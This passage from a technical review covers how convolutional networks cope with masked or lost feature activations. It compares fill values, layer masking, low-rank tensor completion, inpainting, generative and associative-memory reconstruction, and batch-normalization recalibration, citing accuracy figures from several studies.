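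provided that the total curvature is positive. If all the slopes are zero and all the curvatures are equal, this is the ordinary mean. Otherwise, images on which the loss is more sensitive count for more. For example, activations of 0, 0 and 6 have a mean of 2. With zero slopes and curvatures of 4, 4 and 1, the best constant is $6/9$, or about 0.67, because an error on either of the first two images costs four times as much.

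Constants fitted separately can change a class score too much when they are used together. Suppose the loss would fall slightly if one class score rose by 1. The best constant for any single masked unit then raises the score by 1. If an experimenter fits constants for 50 units separately and replaces all 50 units at once, the score rises by 50.

Asiaee found this kind of failure in DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 84.62% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Removing 25% to 75% of the hidden units in the last block left accuracy at 83.2% to 84.6% with two methods that fill in mean values, but at 71.6% to 76.1% with separately fitted constants. Each method selected its own units to remove, which may explain part of the gap.

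Fitting the constants jointly reduced the problem in a small CIFAR-10 convolutional network but did not make them better than means. The test swapped in activations from other images and checked whether the reduced network still chose the same label as the original. With half the final units removed, the two networks agreed 58.2% of the time with jointly fitted constants and 67.5% with a method that used means, though the methods again removed different units. Li and Janson's guarantee covers the exact minimum, not a constant from a local approximation. Such an approximation is accurate near a particular activation, and a fill value can be far from that activation.

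The best fill value also depends on how the network was trained. Li and Janson point out that dropout trains later layers to treat zero as a sign that a feature is unavailable. Zero filling should then cause little spoofing in such a network and could be competitive with the mean, but none of the comparisons above tests this.

### How much damage comes from the size of the change

Even mean filling changes the input to later layers, and a change of that size might lower accuracy regardless of what it removed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They replaced the output of one processing block at a time with its mean, computed for each channel from 256 images. They then shuffled the resulting change across channels and added it to the intact output. A change of (3, 0, −1), for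 example, might become (−1, 3, 0), which is equally large but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

In the smallest version of MambaVision, a network that mixes convolutional, state-space and attention layers, the real and shuffled replacements did almost the same damage. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. The test can detect the loss of content, because the real replacement did more damage than the shuffled one in two transformers, by up to 4.2 points for a single block in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. MambaVision loses little accuracy when any single block is removed (0.34 points on average in this version), so there was little room for the two replacements to differ.

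These experiments removed whole blocks from networks that were not ordinary convolutional classifiers, but they still show that a drop in accuracy after mean filling does not by itself prove that the network needed the missing information. The same control would work for feature maps. An experimenter could shuffle the changes among the masked channels and check whether accuracy falls as far.

### Blank patches and layer masking

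Researchers have studied misleading fill values most closely in images with missing regions, rather than in networks with masked features. However, one remedy from this work fills in features at every layer of the network.

Black or grey patches mislead a classifier through both their colour and their shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, and that ResNets tend to label such pictures accordingly. They tested ResNet-50 on images with 16 × 16 pixel patches blacked out, and calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of patches removed. The area was 0.181 when they removed patches at random and 0.340 when they removed the most informative patches first. If only missing information mattered, removing the most informative patches first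 should have lowered accuracy more. But informative patches tend to be next to one another, so removing them leaves one large hole instead of a crossword.

The outline of a masked region can also reveal the class, since a blacked-out pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. In other cases the colour suggests the wrong class, as when the classifier mistakes a blacked-out prairie grouse for a black grouse.

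A vision transformer can avoid the problem by leaving out the missing patches altogether. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) takes this approach in a model that answers questions about images, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information. A convolutional filter needs a number at every position it covers, so Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which carries a map of the missing positions through the network alongside the features. The map has a 1 for every known position and a 0 for every missing one. At each convolution or small pooling layer, the method proceeds as follows:

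1. Set the activations at all missing positions to zero.
2. Give each missing position next to known ones the average of its known neighbours in a 3 × 3 window, separately in each channel. Treat the new values as known and repeat, once for each cell of the filter's width.
3. Apply the layer to the padded activations.
4. Update the map. An output position counts as known if at least one position under the filter was known.

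The second step, called neighbour padding, prevents a sharp edge between real activations and zeros, which would trigger filters that detect edges. For example, a missing cell whose known neighbours are 3, 4 and 5 gets the value 4. The padding helps only where a filter crosses the boundary, and the next layer's first step erases any values left in the missing region. The fourth step shrinks this region, so that a 3 × 3 filter moving one cell at a time reduces a region five cells wide to three.

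ReLU and batch normalization act on one position at a time, so they need no padding. At a residual addition, a position stays known only if it is known in both inputs. At the final averaging layer, the method divides each channel's average by the known share of the map. If 35 of 49 positions are known and their activations add up to 70, the result is 2 instead of 1.43. This is the usual rescaling by $1/q$, applied only at this layer.

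The table gives areas under the accuracy curve for 16 × 16 patches removed in random order. The last three networks were trained with data augmentation that included grey patches.

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.115 | 0.181 | 0.449 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50 with augmentation | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
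| MobileNet-v3 with augmentation | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet with augmentation | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

In AlexNet, layer masking nearly quadrupled the area compared with black patches. Its advantage was smaller for patches that follow the outlines in the picture. With one segmentation method, the AlexNet areas for these patches were 0.256 for black, 0.337 for grey and 0.405 for layer masking. ResNet-50 with layer masking kept more than 70% top-1 accuracy when half the image's squares were missing.

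Networks trained with data augmentation did better with grey patches than with layer masking, reversing the earlier ranking. The augmented ResNet-50 also did better with black patches than with layer masking, but the other two augmented networks still did badly with black. A fill value is therefore neutral only if the network has learned to ignore it. Augmentation doesn't remove every bias, since the augmented ResNet-50 still seemed to use the shape of the masked region for some classes, such as sunglasses.

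Two variants show how much the filling method matters inside the network. Averaged over several kinds of patch and orders of removal, ResNet-50 had an area of 0.560 with neighbour padding but only 0.450 with zeros instead, hardly better than the 0.440 for plain grey patches. Partial convolution, which scales up a filter's output when some of its inputs are missing, did worse still, with an area of 0.192 on random squares compared with 0.577 for layer masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scaling up the outputs at the edge of a hole strengthens the false edges, which a network can learn to handle during training but not afterwards.

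Layer masking needs no retraining, but it requires access to every layer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) points out that methods that alter a network's internals can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. Neighbour padding also needs surviving activations in the same feature map, so it could fill scattered gaps or a missing region but not an entirely missing channel.

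## Reconstructing missing features from those that remain

Filling the gaps with a constant ignores the features that survived. In split inference, the server usually receives most of a layer, and if the layer is redundant, the received features contain information about the missing ones. Engineers have tried to use that information with matrix algebra, linear prediction, methods for retouching damaged photographs and, more recently, generative models. With up to 30% of a layer missing, the largest share tested on classifiers' own features, the best of these methods recover most of the accuracy that zero filling loses in nearly all the networks tested.

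### How lost packets become masks

There is no standard way to divide a feature tensor into packets. *Tensor Completion Methods for Collaborative Intelligence* (Bragilevsky and Bajić, 2020) borrows a scheme from video streaming and puts one row of one feature map in each packet. A 28 × 28 × 128 layer of ResNet-34 then fills 3,584 packets of 28 activations, and each lost packet leaves a one-row gap in one map. *DFTS2* (Dhondea, Cohen and Bajić, 2021) uses packets of eight rows, so a 56 × 56 map fills seven packets. The server uses the packets' sequence numbers to locate the gaps.

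The way the device packs activations into packets determines the shape of the mask. If it shuffles the activations first, as in Itahara and colleagues' experiment, a lost packet removes scattered elements. If a packet holds a small square of positions from every channel, losing it produces a spatial mask.

The order of the losses matters too. The simplest simulation drops each packet independently with the same probability. Real networks often drop several packets in a row, and the Gilbert–Elliott model imitates this with a link that switches between a good state, in which it delivers packets, and a bad state, in which it loses them. For an overall loss rate $P_B$ and an average burst of $L_B$ packets, the switching probabilities after each packet are

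$$P(\text{bad}\to\text{good})=\frac{1}{L_B},\qquad P(\text{good}\to\text{bad})=\frac{P_B}{L_B(1-P_B)}$$

With a loss rate of 30% and bursts of seven packets, these come to 14% and 6%. The table compares this link with one that loses 30% of packets independently. Both links carry a layer of 64 feature maps, with seven packets per map.

| | Independent losses | Bursts of seven on average |
|---|---|---|
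| Average run of lost packets | 1.4 | 7 |
| Chance of losing a whole feature map | 0.02% | 12% |
| Standard deviation of the share lost | 2.2 points | 6.4 points |

The masked fraction averages 30% in both columns, but the bursts mask about eight entire feature maps per image. Most reconstruction methods need part of a map to reconstruct the rest.

### Completing a low-rank tensor

Take a matrix with one missing entry:

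$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&?\end{pmatrix}$$

If the second row is a multiple of the first, the missing entry must be 1. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank 1. In general, the rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. Low-rank completion chooses the missing entries so that the rank stays low. The true value could have been 7, in which case this method gives the wrong answer.

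Finding the lowest rank is impractical for large matrices, so the usual algorithms work on singular values. These are non-negative numbers that measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes to the matrix, and a rank-1 matrix has only one that isn't zero. With 0 in the gap, the example has singular values of 4.83 and 0.83. Shrinkage subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value, stopping at zero, and rebuilds the matrix. Subtracting 0.5 moves the missing entry from 0 to 0.35. It also changes the three known entries, so the algorithm restores them and repeats. The missing entry rises to 0.69, then 0.80, and settles near 0.85, because the subtraction keeps pulling it down. A smaller subtraction gets closer to 1 but needs more rounds.

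Shrinkage reduces the sum of the singular values, which is not always the same as reducing the rank. If a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), filling in 4 gives it rank 1, but the sum of the singular values is smallest when the missing entry is 1.

To apply this to a feature tensor, the algorithm first unfolds the tensor into a matrix. One unfolding of a 28 × 28 × 128 tensor has 128 rows, one per channel, and 784 columns, one per position. Its rank is low if the feature maps are mixtures of a smaller number of maps. The other two unfoldings are arranged by height and by width. SiLRTC, short for Simple Low Rank Tensor Completion, uses all three:

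1. Fill the gaps with zeros.
2. Unfold the tensor in each of the three ways, shrink the singular values and fold the result back.
3. Take a weighted average of the three results.
4. Put the received features back in their places.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically for 50 rounds.

HaLRTC, the "high accuracy" version, keeps a separate estimate for each unfolding. It also tracks how far each estimate is from the shared one and uses the difference as a correction in the next round. The amount it subtracts shrinks by a factor of 1.2 every round, so after 50 rounds it is thousands of times smaller. This weakens the effect that keeps the entry at 0.85 in the small example.

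Neither algorithm needs training data. Bragilevsky and Bajić were unsure whether feature tensors are low-rank, because tiny changes to an image can cause large changes in a network's deeper layers. The earlier evidence that a layer's activations vary in relatively few directions doesn't resolve this doubt, because it concerned variation across many images, while tensor completion needs regularity within the features of a single image.

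### Predicting a packet from its neighbours

Bragilevsky and Bajić also designed a faster method specifically for features, called ALTeC (Adaptive Linear Tensor Completion). It estimates row $i$ of channel $c$ as a weighted sum of the same row in every other channel and the rows just above and below it:

$$\hat x_i^{(c)}=\sum_{j\neq c}w_j\,x_i^{(j)}+w_{\text{above}}\,x_{i-1}^{(c)}+w_{\text{below}}\,x_{i+1}^{(c)}$$

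The weights were fitted by least squares on 5,000 ImageNet images, which need no labels, and averaged so that each channel has one set of weights for all its rows. A layer with 128 channels needs 130 × 128 = 16,640 weights. The weights work only for the layer and network they were fitted on.

If some of the neighbouring rows are missing too, ALTeC counts them as zero. When the link loses 30% of the rows independently, the prediction is 30% too small on average, the same problem that unscaled masks cause in a convolution. Dividing the prediction by the fraction of rows received would correct the average, but the published algorithm does not do this.

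*CALTeC* (Dhondea, Cohen and Bajić, 2021) needs no training because it fits a new prediction for each missing packet. It first finds the nearest packet that arrived in the same feature map. It then searches the other maps for the one that correlates best with this map at the received packet's position, and fits a scale $a$ and a shift $b$ that turn the other map's values there into this map's. It fills the gap by applying $a$ and $b$ to the other map's values at the missing packet's position.

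Suppose the nearest surviving packet contains 3, 5 and 7, and another map has 1, 2 and 3 in the same place. Then $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. If the other map has 4, 0 and 2 at the gap, CALTeC fills in 9, 1 and 5. The method relies on the two maps having the same relationship in both places. It picks the map with the highest correlation, so it skips a map that is an exact negative of the damaged one, even though $a=-1$ would reproduce the missing values perfectly.

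### Letting the surroundings flow into the gap

Inpainting, the repair of damaged areas in a picture, uses only the surroundings of a gap within the same feature map. Bajić (2021), in *Latent-Space Inpainting for Packet Loss Concealment in Collaborative Object Detection*, tried two algorithms based on the equation

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}=-\left(v_x\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}+v_y\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial y}\right)$$

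Here $I$ is the brightness at position $(x, y)$, $t$ counts the steps of the repair, and $(v_x, v_y)$ is the direction and speed at which values move. If brightness rises by 2 per pixel to the right and values move right at one pixel per step, the brightness at a fixed point falls by 2 per step as darker values arrive from the left. The algorithm moves values inward from the edge of the gap until the gap is full.

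The equation describes photographs well, but feature maps can look very different. Bajić checked whether the equation still holds after the usual operations of a convolutional network. A ReLU multiplies every term by the same slope, so a flow that satisfies the equation before the ReLU also satisfies it afterwards. Halving the size of a map halves the flow. After max pooling with small windows, the equation holds approximately. For a convolution, the derivation treats the flow as constant across the filter's window, which is reasonable for small filters and smooth regions but not at the boundary between two objects.

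The table compares the methods. The times come from three different layers and two different machines, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | What must be true of the features | Training | If a whole feature map is missing | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLRTC, HaLRTC | The tensor is close to low-rank | None | It stays at zero | 6 to 12 seconds for 50 rounds |
| ALTeC | Fixed weights relate each row to its neighbours and to other maps | Several hours for each layer | It predicts the map from the others | 0.03 to 0.10 seconds |
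| CALTeC | Some other map is locally a scaled and shifted copy | None | It fills in zeros | 0.08 to 0.19 seconds |
| Inpainting | Values continue smoothly across the gap | None | It has nothing to work from | 0.14 seconds |

The fourth column matters for anyone who masks whole channels. Low-rank completion minimizes the sum of singular values, which is always smallest for a fully missing map when every entry is zero, so it fills the map with zeros. Of these methods, only ALTeC can reconstruct such a map.

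### Accuracy before and after recovery

Two studies from the same research group provide most of the measurements. In the first, *Error Resilient Collaborative Intelligence via Low-Rank Tensor Completion* (2021), Bragilevsky and Bajić split VGG16 at a 14 × 14 × 512 layer and ResNet-34 at a 28 × 28 × 128 layer. They simulated independent losses 100 times for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. Without losses, VGG16 scored 56.2% on these images and ResNet-34 scored 58.1%. The table shows top-1 accuracy, and the paper reports the full results.

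| Network | Packets lost | Zeros | SiLRTC | HaLRTC | ALTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 55.8% | 55.7% |
| VGG16 | 30% | 52.6% | 53.1% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 5% | 57.6% | 57.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 10% | 54.6% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 20% | 40.9% | 49.6% | 56.3% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 30% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 41.2% |

At 30% loss, zero filling lowered accuracy by less than four points in VGG16 and by more than 42 in ResNet-34. The VGG16 layer follows a ReLU, so more than 75% of its activations are zero even without losses. The ResNet-34 layer is the output of a residual addition and contains almost no zeros. This supports the idea that zero is a fairly harmless fill value after a ReLU and a damaging one elsewhere, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Zero filling also leaves little accuracy for reconstruction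 to recover in VGG16, where even the best method recovered less than a quarter of what was lost.

By the $p_{90}$ measure, interpolated between the tested loss rates, ResNet-34 tolerated about 12% loss when missing features were replaced with zeros, nearly 20% when they were reconstructed with ALTeC, and more than 30% with HaLRTC. A third general method, which approximates the tensor by a sum of simple products, did about as well as SiLRTC.

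HaLRTC leads only when it has enough time to run. On this layer, 50 rounds took between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds per image. When Bragilevsky and Bajić limited every method to the time ALTeC needs, HaLRTC completed at most three rounds and did no better than filling in zeros. ALTeC then gave the highest accuracy at every loss rate.

The comparison omits filling with the dataset mean, which takes almost no computing time. In Ulhaq's test, simple filling lowered accuracy by 5 points when 20% of a ResNet-34 layer of the same size was missing. In the comparison, the same loss rate lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with HaLRTC, 6.1 with ALTeC and 8.5 with SiLRTC. The two tests used different images and differently shaped gaps, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the more elaborate methods probably do better than filling with zeros partly because any fill other than zeros would help.

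The second study covers more networks and uses bursty losses. Dhondea and colleagues tested the networks on 882 images from ten ImageNet classes, but the networks still chose among all 1,000 classes. They averaged the results over bursts of one to seven packets, so the figures do not show the effect of burst length separately. The table gives top-1 accuracy at 30% loss.

| Network and layer size | No loss | Zeros | SiLRTC | HaLRTC | ALTeC | CALTeC | Inpainting |
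|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 56 × 56 × 64 | 85.4% | 34.1% | 57.4% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 69.7% | 58.8% |
| ResNet-18, 28 × 28 × 128 | 85.4% | 65.7% | 26.0% | 77.0% | 81.6% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34, 56 × 56 × 64 | 85.8% | 26.3% | 57.2% | 72.8% | 63.2% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DenseNet-121, 56 × 56 × 128 | 89.0% | 42.2% | 13.9% | 83.4% | 78.9% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, 56 × 56 × 24 | 86.3% | 0.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 71.6% | 65.1% | 61.1% |

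ALTeC is best in two rows, CALTeC in two and HaLRTC in one. At 10% loss, the choice among methods other than SiLRTC hardly matters, since they all stayed within four points of the intact accuracy in all five cases.

Filling in missing features with SiLRTC often gave lower accuracy than replacing them with zeros. In DenseNet-121, losing 1% of the packets lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 88.5% with zeros and to 72.7% with SiLRTC. The algorithm restores the received features after every round, so the entire difference comes from the values it filled in for the missing 1%. Dhondea and colleagues suggest that more than 50 rounds might help. The settings may also contribute, because SiLRTC in its usual form draws its scaling factors at random.

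The EfficientNet-B0 results show that a collapse in accuracy under zero filling is a poor measure of how much information is missing. At 30% loss, the network was almost at chance level with zeros, but each of the five methods brought it back above 60% using only the features that arrived. Those features still held most of what the network needed, and the zeros themselves caused most of the drop in accuracy.

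### Object detection as a contrast

An object detector has to locate and name every object in an image, so it might need more of its features than a classifier does. Bajić tested this on 5,000 photographs with YOLOv3, split at a 64 × 64 × 256 layer. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and treats a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one well enough. When 5% of the packets were lost and the gaps were filled with zeros, the score fell from 0.56 to about 0.36. The same loss rate lowered the accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet-34 by about half a percentage point or less.

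| Recovery method for YOLOv3 | Average gain over zeros, 0 to 30% loss | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SiLRTC, 50 rounds | 0.10 | 17 seconds |
| SiLRTC, 250 rounds | 0.31 | 83 seconds |
| Inpainting (two algorithms) | 0.38 | 0.14 seconds |

Inpainting was more accurate than SiLRTC and over 100 times faster. The comparison did not include HaLRTC, the stronger of the two low-rank methods on classifiers.

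The detector's fragility could come from its task or from how its features were split into packets. Bajić laid the 256 feature maps side by side in one large picture, 16 to a row, and cut it into strips eight pixels high. Each lost packet removed the same eight rows from 16 maps at once, so features that could have replaced one another were more likely to disappear together. Some classifiers are just as fragile as the detector. EfficientNet-B0 lost 11 points of accuracy at 1% loss and fell to 17.4% accuracy at 10% loss.

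### When a closer reconstruction gives a worse label

As with constant fill values, a smaller squared error does not guarantee a better label. Suppose the label is correct whenever feature A is larger than feature B, and the true values are 5 and 4. A reconstruction of 4.4 and 4.6 gives the wrong label with a squared error of 0.72, while a reconstruction of 8 and 7 gives the right label despite a squared error of 18.

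Minimising squared error also produces values that rarely occur in the network. If the surviving features leave it equally likely that a missing activation was 0 or 10, the best guess by squared error is 5, with an expected error of 25. Picking 0 or 10 at random doubles the expected error to 50, but gives later layers a value like those they received in training. Which choice gives the better label depends on those layers.

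The look of a reconstruction is also an unreliable guide to classification accuracy. Dhondea and colleagues show one damaged feature map from a picture of a starfish, in which ALTeC seems to restore the texture best. Over the whole test set, however, the classifier labeled more images correctly when CALTeC repaired that layer.

A perfect reconstruction only restores the intact network's prediction, which may be wrong. Bragilevsky and Bajić describe a picture of a sleeping bag that the intact VGG16 labelled "cloak" with 75% confidence. After 30% packet loss, the network labelled the picture correctly when the features were repaired with ALTeC, while the other three methods resulted in "cloak" again.

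### Generative and learned completion

Generative models can fill a gap with plausible values instead of averages. *Generative Feature Imputing* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which is trained to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. The sender compresses a 512 × 512 image into a small feature tensor and puts each 4 × 4 square of positions, with all its channels, into one packet. At the receiver, where the positions of the missing squares are known, the diffusion model starts from noise and fills in those squares, guided by the ones that arrived. A decoder then turns the completed tensor back into an image, and a separate vision transformer classifies it.

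On ImageNet, the transformer labelled about 79% of images correctly at a packet error rate of 10% and about 72% at 48%. With conventional image compression, accuracy was below 30% even at the 10% error rate. The diffusion model converged in about eight steps when 13% of packets failed and 16 when 47% failed, far fewer than the hundreds such models usually take to generate whole images.

However, the sender estimated which parts of each picture mattered most for its label and transmitted those with more power, so the missing packets were not a random sample but came mainly from the background. The high accuracy at 48% therefore reflects this protection as well as the diffusion model. The missing features also belonged to an image compressor, and the classifier received a complete picture with no gaps in its own layers.

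In the same experiments, the images had larger pixel errors than conventionally compressed ones at packet error rates below 0.1%, but they were closer to the originals on a measure of how similar pictures look to people.

A newer approach trains the repair together with the rest of the system. In the method of Li, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *SoM-MTM*, each packet holds one token, the list of features that a vision transformer computes for one patch of the image. The receiver puts the same learned token in every gap. A further transformer then refines all the tokens by comparing them with one another, and it also receives a list of which ones were missing. Li and colleagues report typical gains over earlier transmission methods of 8% under familiar conditions and 23% under unfamiliar ones. The encoder and the final task network can adapt during training as well, so these gains don't show what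 the repair step would do for a classifier that nobody retrained. (The adapter that Okada and Nishio trained for lossy links isn't a form of reconstruction, since it changes the features before the device sends them.)

### Recovery by associative memory

An associative memory retrieves a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. The classic design is the Hopfield network, which connects every unit to every other. In its simplest form, each unit is +1 or −1, and the weight between two units is positive if they agree in the stored pattern and negative if they differ. Each unit repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others.

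Suppose the stored pattern is (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the last unit is missing, so the network starts from (+1, +1, −1, 0). In the stored pattern, the last unit differs from the first two and matches the third, so its weights are −1, −1 and +1. Its weighted sum is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so the unit becomes −1. The pattern is now complete, and further updates leave it unchanged.

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) added such a memory to the last hidden layer of AlexNet, which has 4,096 units. They set its weights using only whole objects from five categories, such as chairs and faces. They then showed the network objects with most of their pixels hidden and let the memory run until no unit changed sign. A linear classifier trained only on whole objects labelled 57% of these images correctly, against 20% by chance. Accuracy was significantly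 higher than with AlexNet's features without the memory.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* and extended it to vehicles partly covered by other real objects. Both columns use the same kind of AlexNet features, reduced to two values each.

| Test images | Without the memory | With the memory |
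|---|---|---|
| Objects with over 70% hidden by a plain mask | 40.9% | 46.8% |
| Vehicles behind other real objects | 48.6% | 46.0% |
| Whole vehicles | 85.4% | 77.7% |

The memory helped only with plain masks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a plain mask mostly silences features, while a real object in front also activates misleading ones. They also point to the limited capacity of Hopfield networks. A network of $N$ units can store only about $0.15N$ patterns before false ones start to appear, which is about 610 for 4,096 units. Zhu and colleagues stored 500, but storing even one pattern for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would exceed the limit.

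In all these tests the experimenters hid pixels, which changes nearly every feature in the last hidden layer. A random feature mask leaves the other features unchanged, and the positions of the gaps may be known. Reconstruction should then be easier, because the memory could hold the surviving units fixed and update only the missing ones. Zeroed features also resemble the silencing that Zhu and colleagues associate with plain masks. Neither experiment included a feature mask, and the drop of nearly eight points on whole vehicles suggests that the memory would reduce accuracy when few features are missing.

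### Beyond 30% loss

The tests of SiLRTC, HaLRTC, ALTeC, CALTeC and inpainting all stop at a loss rate of 30%, a common upper limit in research on video streaming. Huang and colleagues tested losses of about 50%, but on an image compressor's features, and the Hopfield tests hid more than 70% of an object in the image rather than in a classifier's features. It is therefore unknown how well any of these methods would restore a convolutional classifier with half or more of a layer missing.

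Counting unknowns gives a rough limit on how many missing entries low-rank completion can recover. A matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and rank $r$ is determined by $r(m+n-r)$ numbers, so at least that many entries must remain. For the 128 × 784 unfolding of the ResNet-34 layer, a rank of 20 requires 17,840 of the 100,352 entries, so up to 82% could be missing. At rank 60, only 49% could be. Practical algorithms need more entries than this, and real features are only approximately low-rank.

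The linear predictors will probably start to fail at lower loss rates. At 70% independent loss, ALTeC's unscaled predictions would average only 30% of their correct size. CALTeC needs another feature map in which two particular packets both arrived. At 30% independent loss, 49% of the other maps meet this condition, but at 70% only 9% do, or about six of the 63 other maps in the larger ResNet-18 layer.

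## Recalibrating or retraining the damaged network

An engineer can adapt the rest of the network to the remaining features instead of filling the gaps. The smallest change is recalibration, which re-estimates the stored means and variances of batch normalization and leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining also adjusts some or all of the weights. Both methods have helped networks recover from near-chance accuracy, although most measurements come from networks that permanently lost weights or filters.

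### Re-estimating the stored statistics

Masking changes the sums that enter a normalization layer, but the layer still uses a mean and a variance from the intact network. Recalibration replaces those two numbers for every channel:

1. Fix the mask.
2. Pass a sample of training images through the damaged network. The images need no labels.
3. At each normalization layer, measure the mean and variance of every channel over all the sample images and positions.
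4. Store the new values in place of the old ones, and leave all the weights as they are, including the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$.

During this pass, each layer normalizes with the current batch's statistics, as in training, so later layers receive inputs that the earlier layers have already corrected.

For example, a channel might have $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$, a stored mean of 4 and a stored standard deviation of 2. The sample has two cats and two dogs, and the mask halves every sum.

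| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact sum | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Intact sum, normalized | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Masked sum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked sum, old statistics | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Masked sum, new statistics | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With the old statistics, all four normalized values are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the channel no longer separates cats from dogs. The masked sums have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and storing these as the new statistics restores the channel exactly.

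The sample has to be large enough, partly because normalization layers usually store a moving average. With a common default setting, each batch replaces 10% of the stored value, so 12% of the starting value remains after 20 batches and 0.5% after 50. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *EagleEye*, reset the averages and updated them over 100 batches, which took about ten seconds on one graphics processor for an ImageNet network.

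Their experiment is the closest to masking feature maps, because they removed whole filters. In each layer of MobileNet, a compact convolutional network, they pruned a random share of the filters, choosing those with the smallest weights. Accuracy collapsed and had almost no correlation (0.08) with the same networks' accuracy after fine-tuning. After recalibration, the correlation was 0.79. An accuracy curve measured with outdated statistics can therefore be a very poor guide to how well a damaged network could still perform.

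### Signal collapse

Saikumar and Varghese use the name signal collapse for the loss of activation variance with depth in pruned networks. For layer $\ell$, they compare the variance of the activations in the pruned and intact networks:

$$r_\ell=\frac{\text{Var}_\ell^{\text{pruned}}}{\text{Var}_\ell^{\text{intact}}}$$

The signal collapses if $r_\ell$ approaches zero towards the last layer. If a normalization layer still divides by the undamaged network's standard deviation, the shrinkage remains and the next layer shrinks the signal further. Dividing by the damaged network's standard deviation restores the normal variance at that layer, so the shrinkage can't accumulate.

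In a MobileNet trained on ImageNet, the ratio stayed near 1 after 40% of the weights were removed. With 90% removed, it was below 0.1 from about layer 22 onwards. A ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights removed gave the same label to more than 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Saikumar and Varghese removed the smallest weights in one step, then recalibrated with 50 batches of 128 images (6,400 in total, or about 0.5% of the ImageNet training set). They call this method REFLOW. The intact MobileNet scored 71.96%, and the intact ResNet-20 scored 91.57%.

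| Weights removed | MobileNet, ImageNet: before | After | Share of the loss recovered | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.2% | 71.6% | 87% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 62.6% | 70.5% | 84% | 88.4% | 90.7% |
| 60% | 41.9% | 67.8% | 86% | 85.2% | 89.5% |
| 70% | 6.8% | 61.5% | 84% | 78.8% | 86.7% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 43.4% | 60% | 54.0% | 78.5% |
| 90% | – | – | – | 11.8% | 49.2% |

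By interpolation, MobileNet could lose about 47% of its weights before its accuracy fell below 90% of the original. With recalibration, it could lose about 65%.

Larger ImageNet networks recovered even more accuracy with 80% of their weights removed. ResNet-101 went from 4.1% to 64.1%, ResNet-152 from 0.9% to 68.2%, and ResNeXt-101 from about 4% to 78.9%. RegNetX-32GF, which has nearly 107 million parameters, reached 73.0%. *Post-training deep neural network pruning via layer-wise calibration* (2021) reports a similar result for networks with 50% of their weights removed. Re-collecting statistics and correcting the remaining weights kept many ImageNet models within several points of their original accuracy.

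Recalibration also did better than some methods that change the weights. CHITA, which adjusts the remaining weights using an estimate of the loss's curvature, reached 29.8% accuracy on MobileNet at 80% sparsity, compared with 43.4% for recalibration. At 40% and 50% sparsity, however, recalibrating with small batches gave lower accuracy than keeping the old statistics, presumably because the old values were only slightly wrong and the new ones were noisy.

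Saikumar and Varghese also recalibrated the 80%-sparse MobileNet one layer at a time. Most of the accuracy gain came from the later layers, whether they worked forwards from the first normalization layer or backwards from the last. They conclude that pruning affects the later layers disproportionately.

Shrinkage from earlier layers accumulates in the later ones, so the order of the gains doesn't prove that the later layers were themselves damaged more. In the earlier example of 25 layers that each lose 10% of the variance, recalibrating only the first five leaves 12% of the variance at the end ($0.9^{20}$), whereas recalibrating only the last layer restores its variance completely. Recalibrating the last layer can't bring back differences between images that earlier ReLUs have erased, so the other layers still need new statistics.

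### From removed weights to masked features

These experiments removed weights, but the repair should work for a fixed feature mask too, because recalibration depends only on the sums that reach a normalization layer, not on what changed them. It also corrects the shift in the mean that masking causes. If a faulty chip always drops the same features, an engineer can recalibrate the network by running sample images through that chip, without knowing which features are missing.

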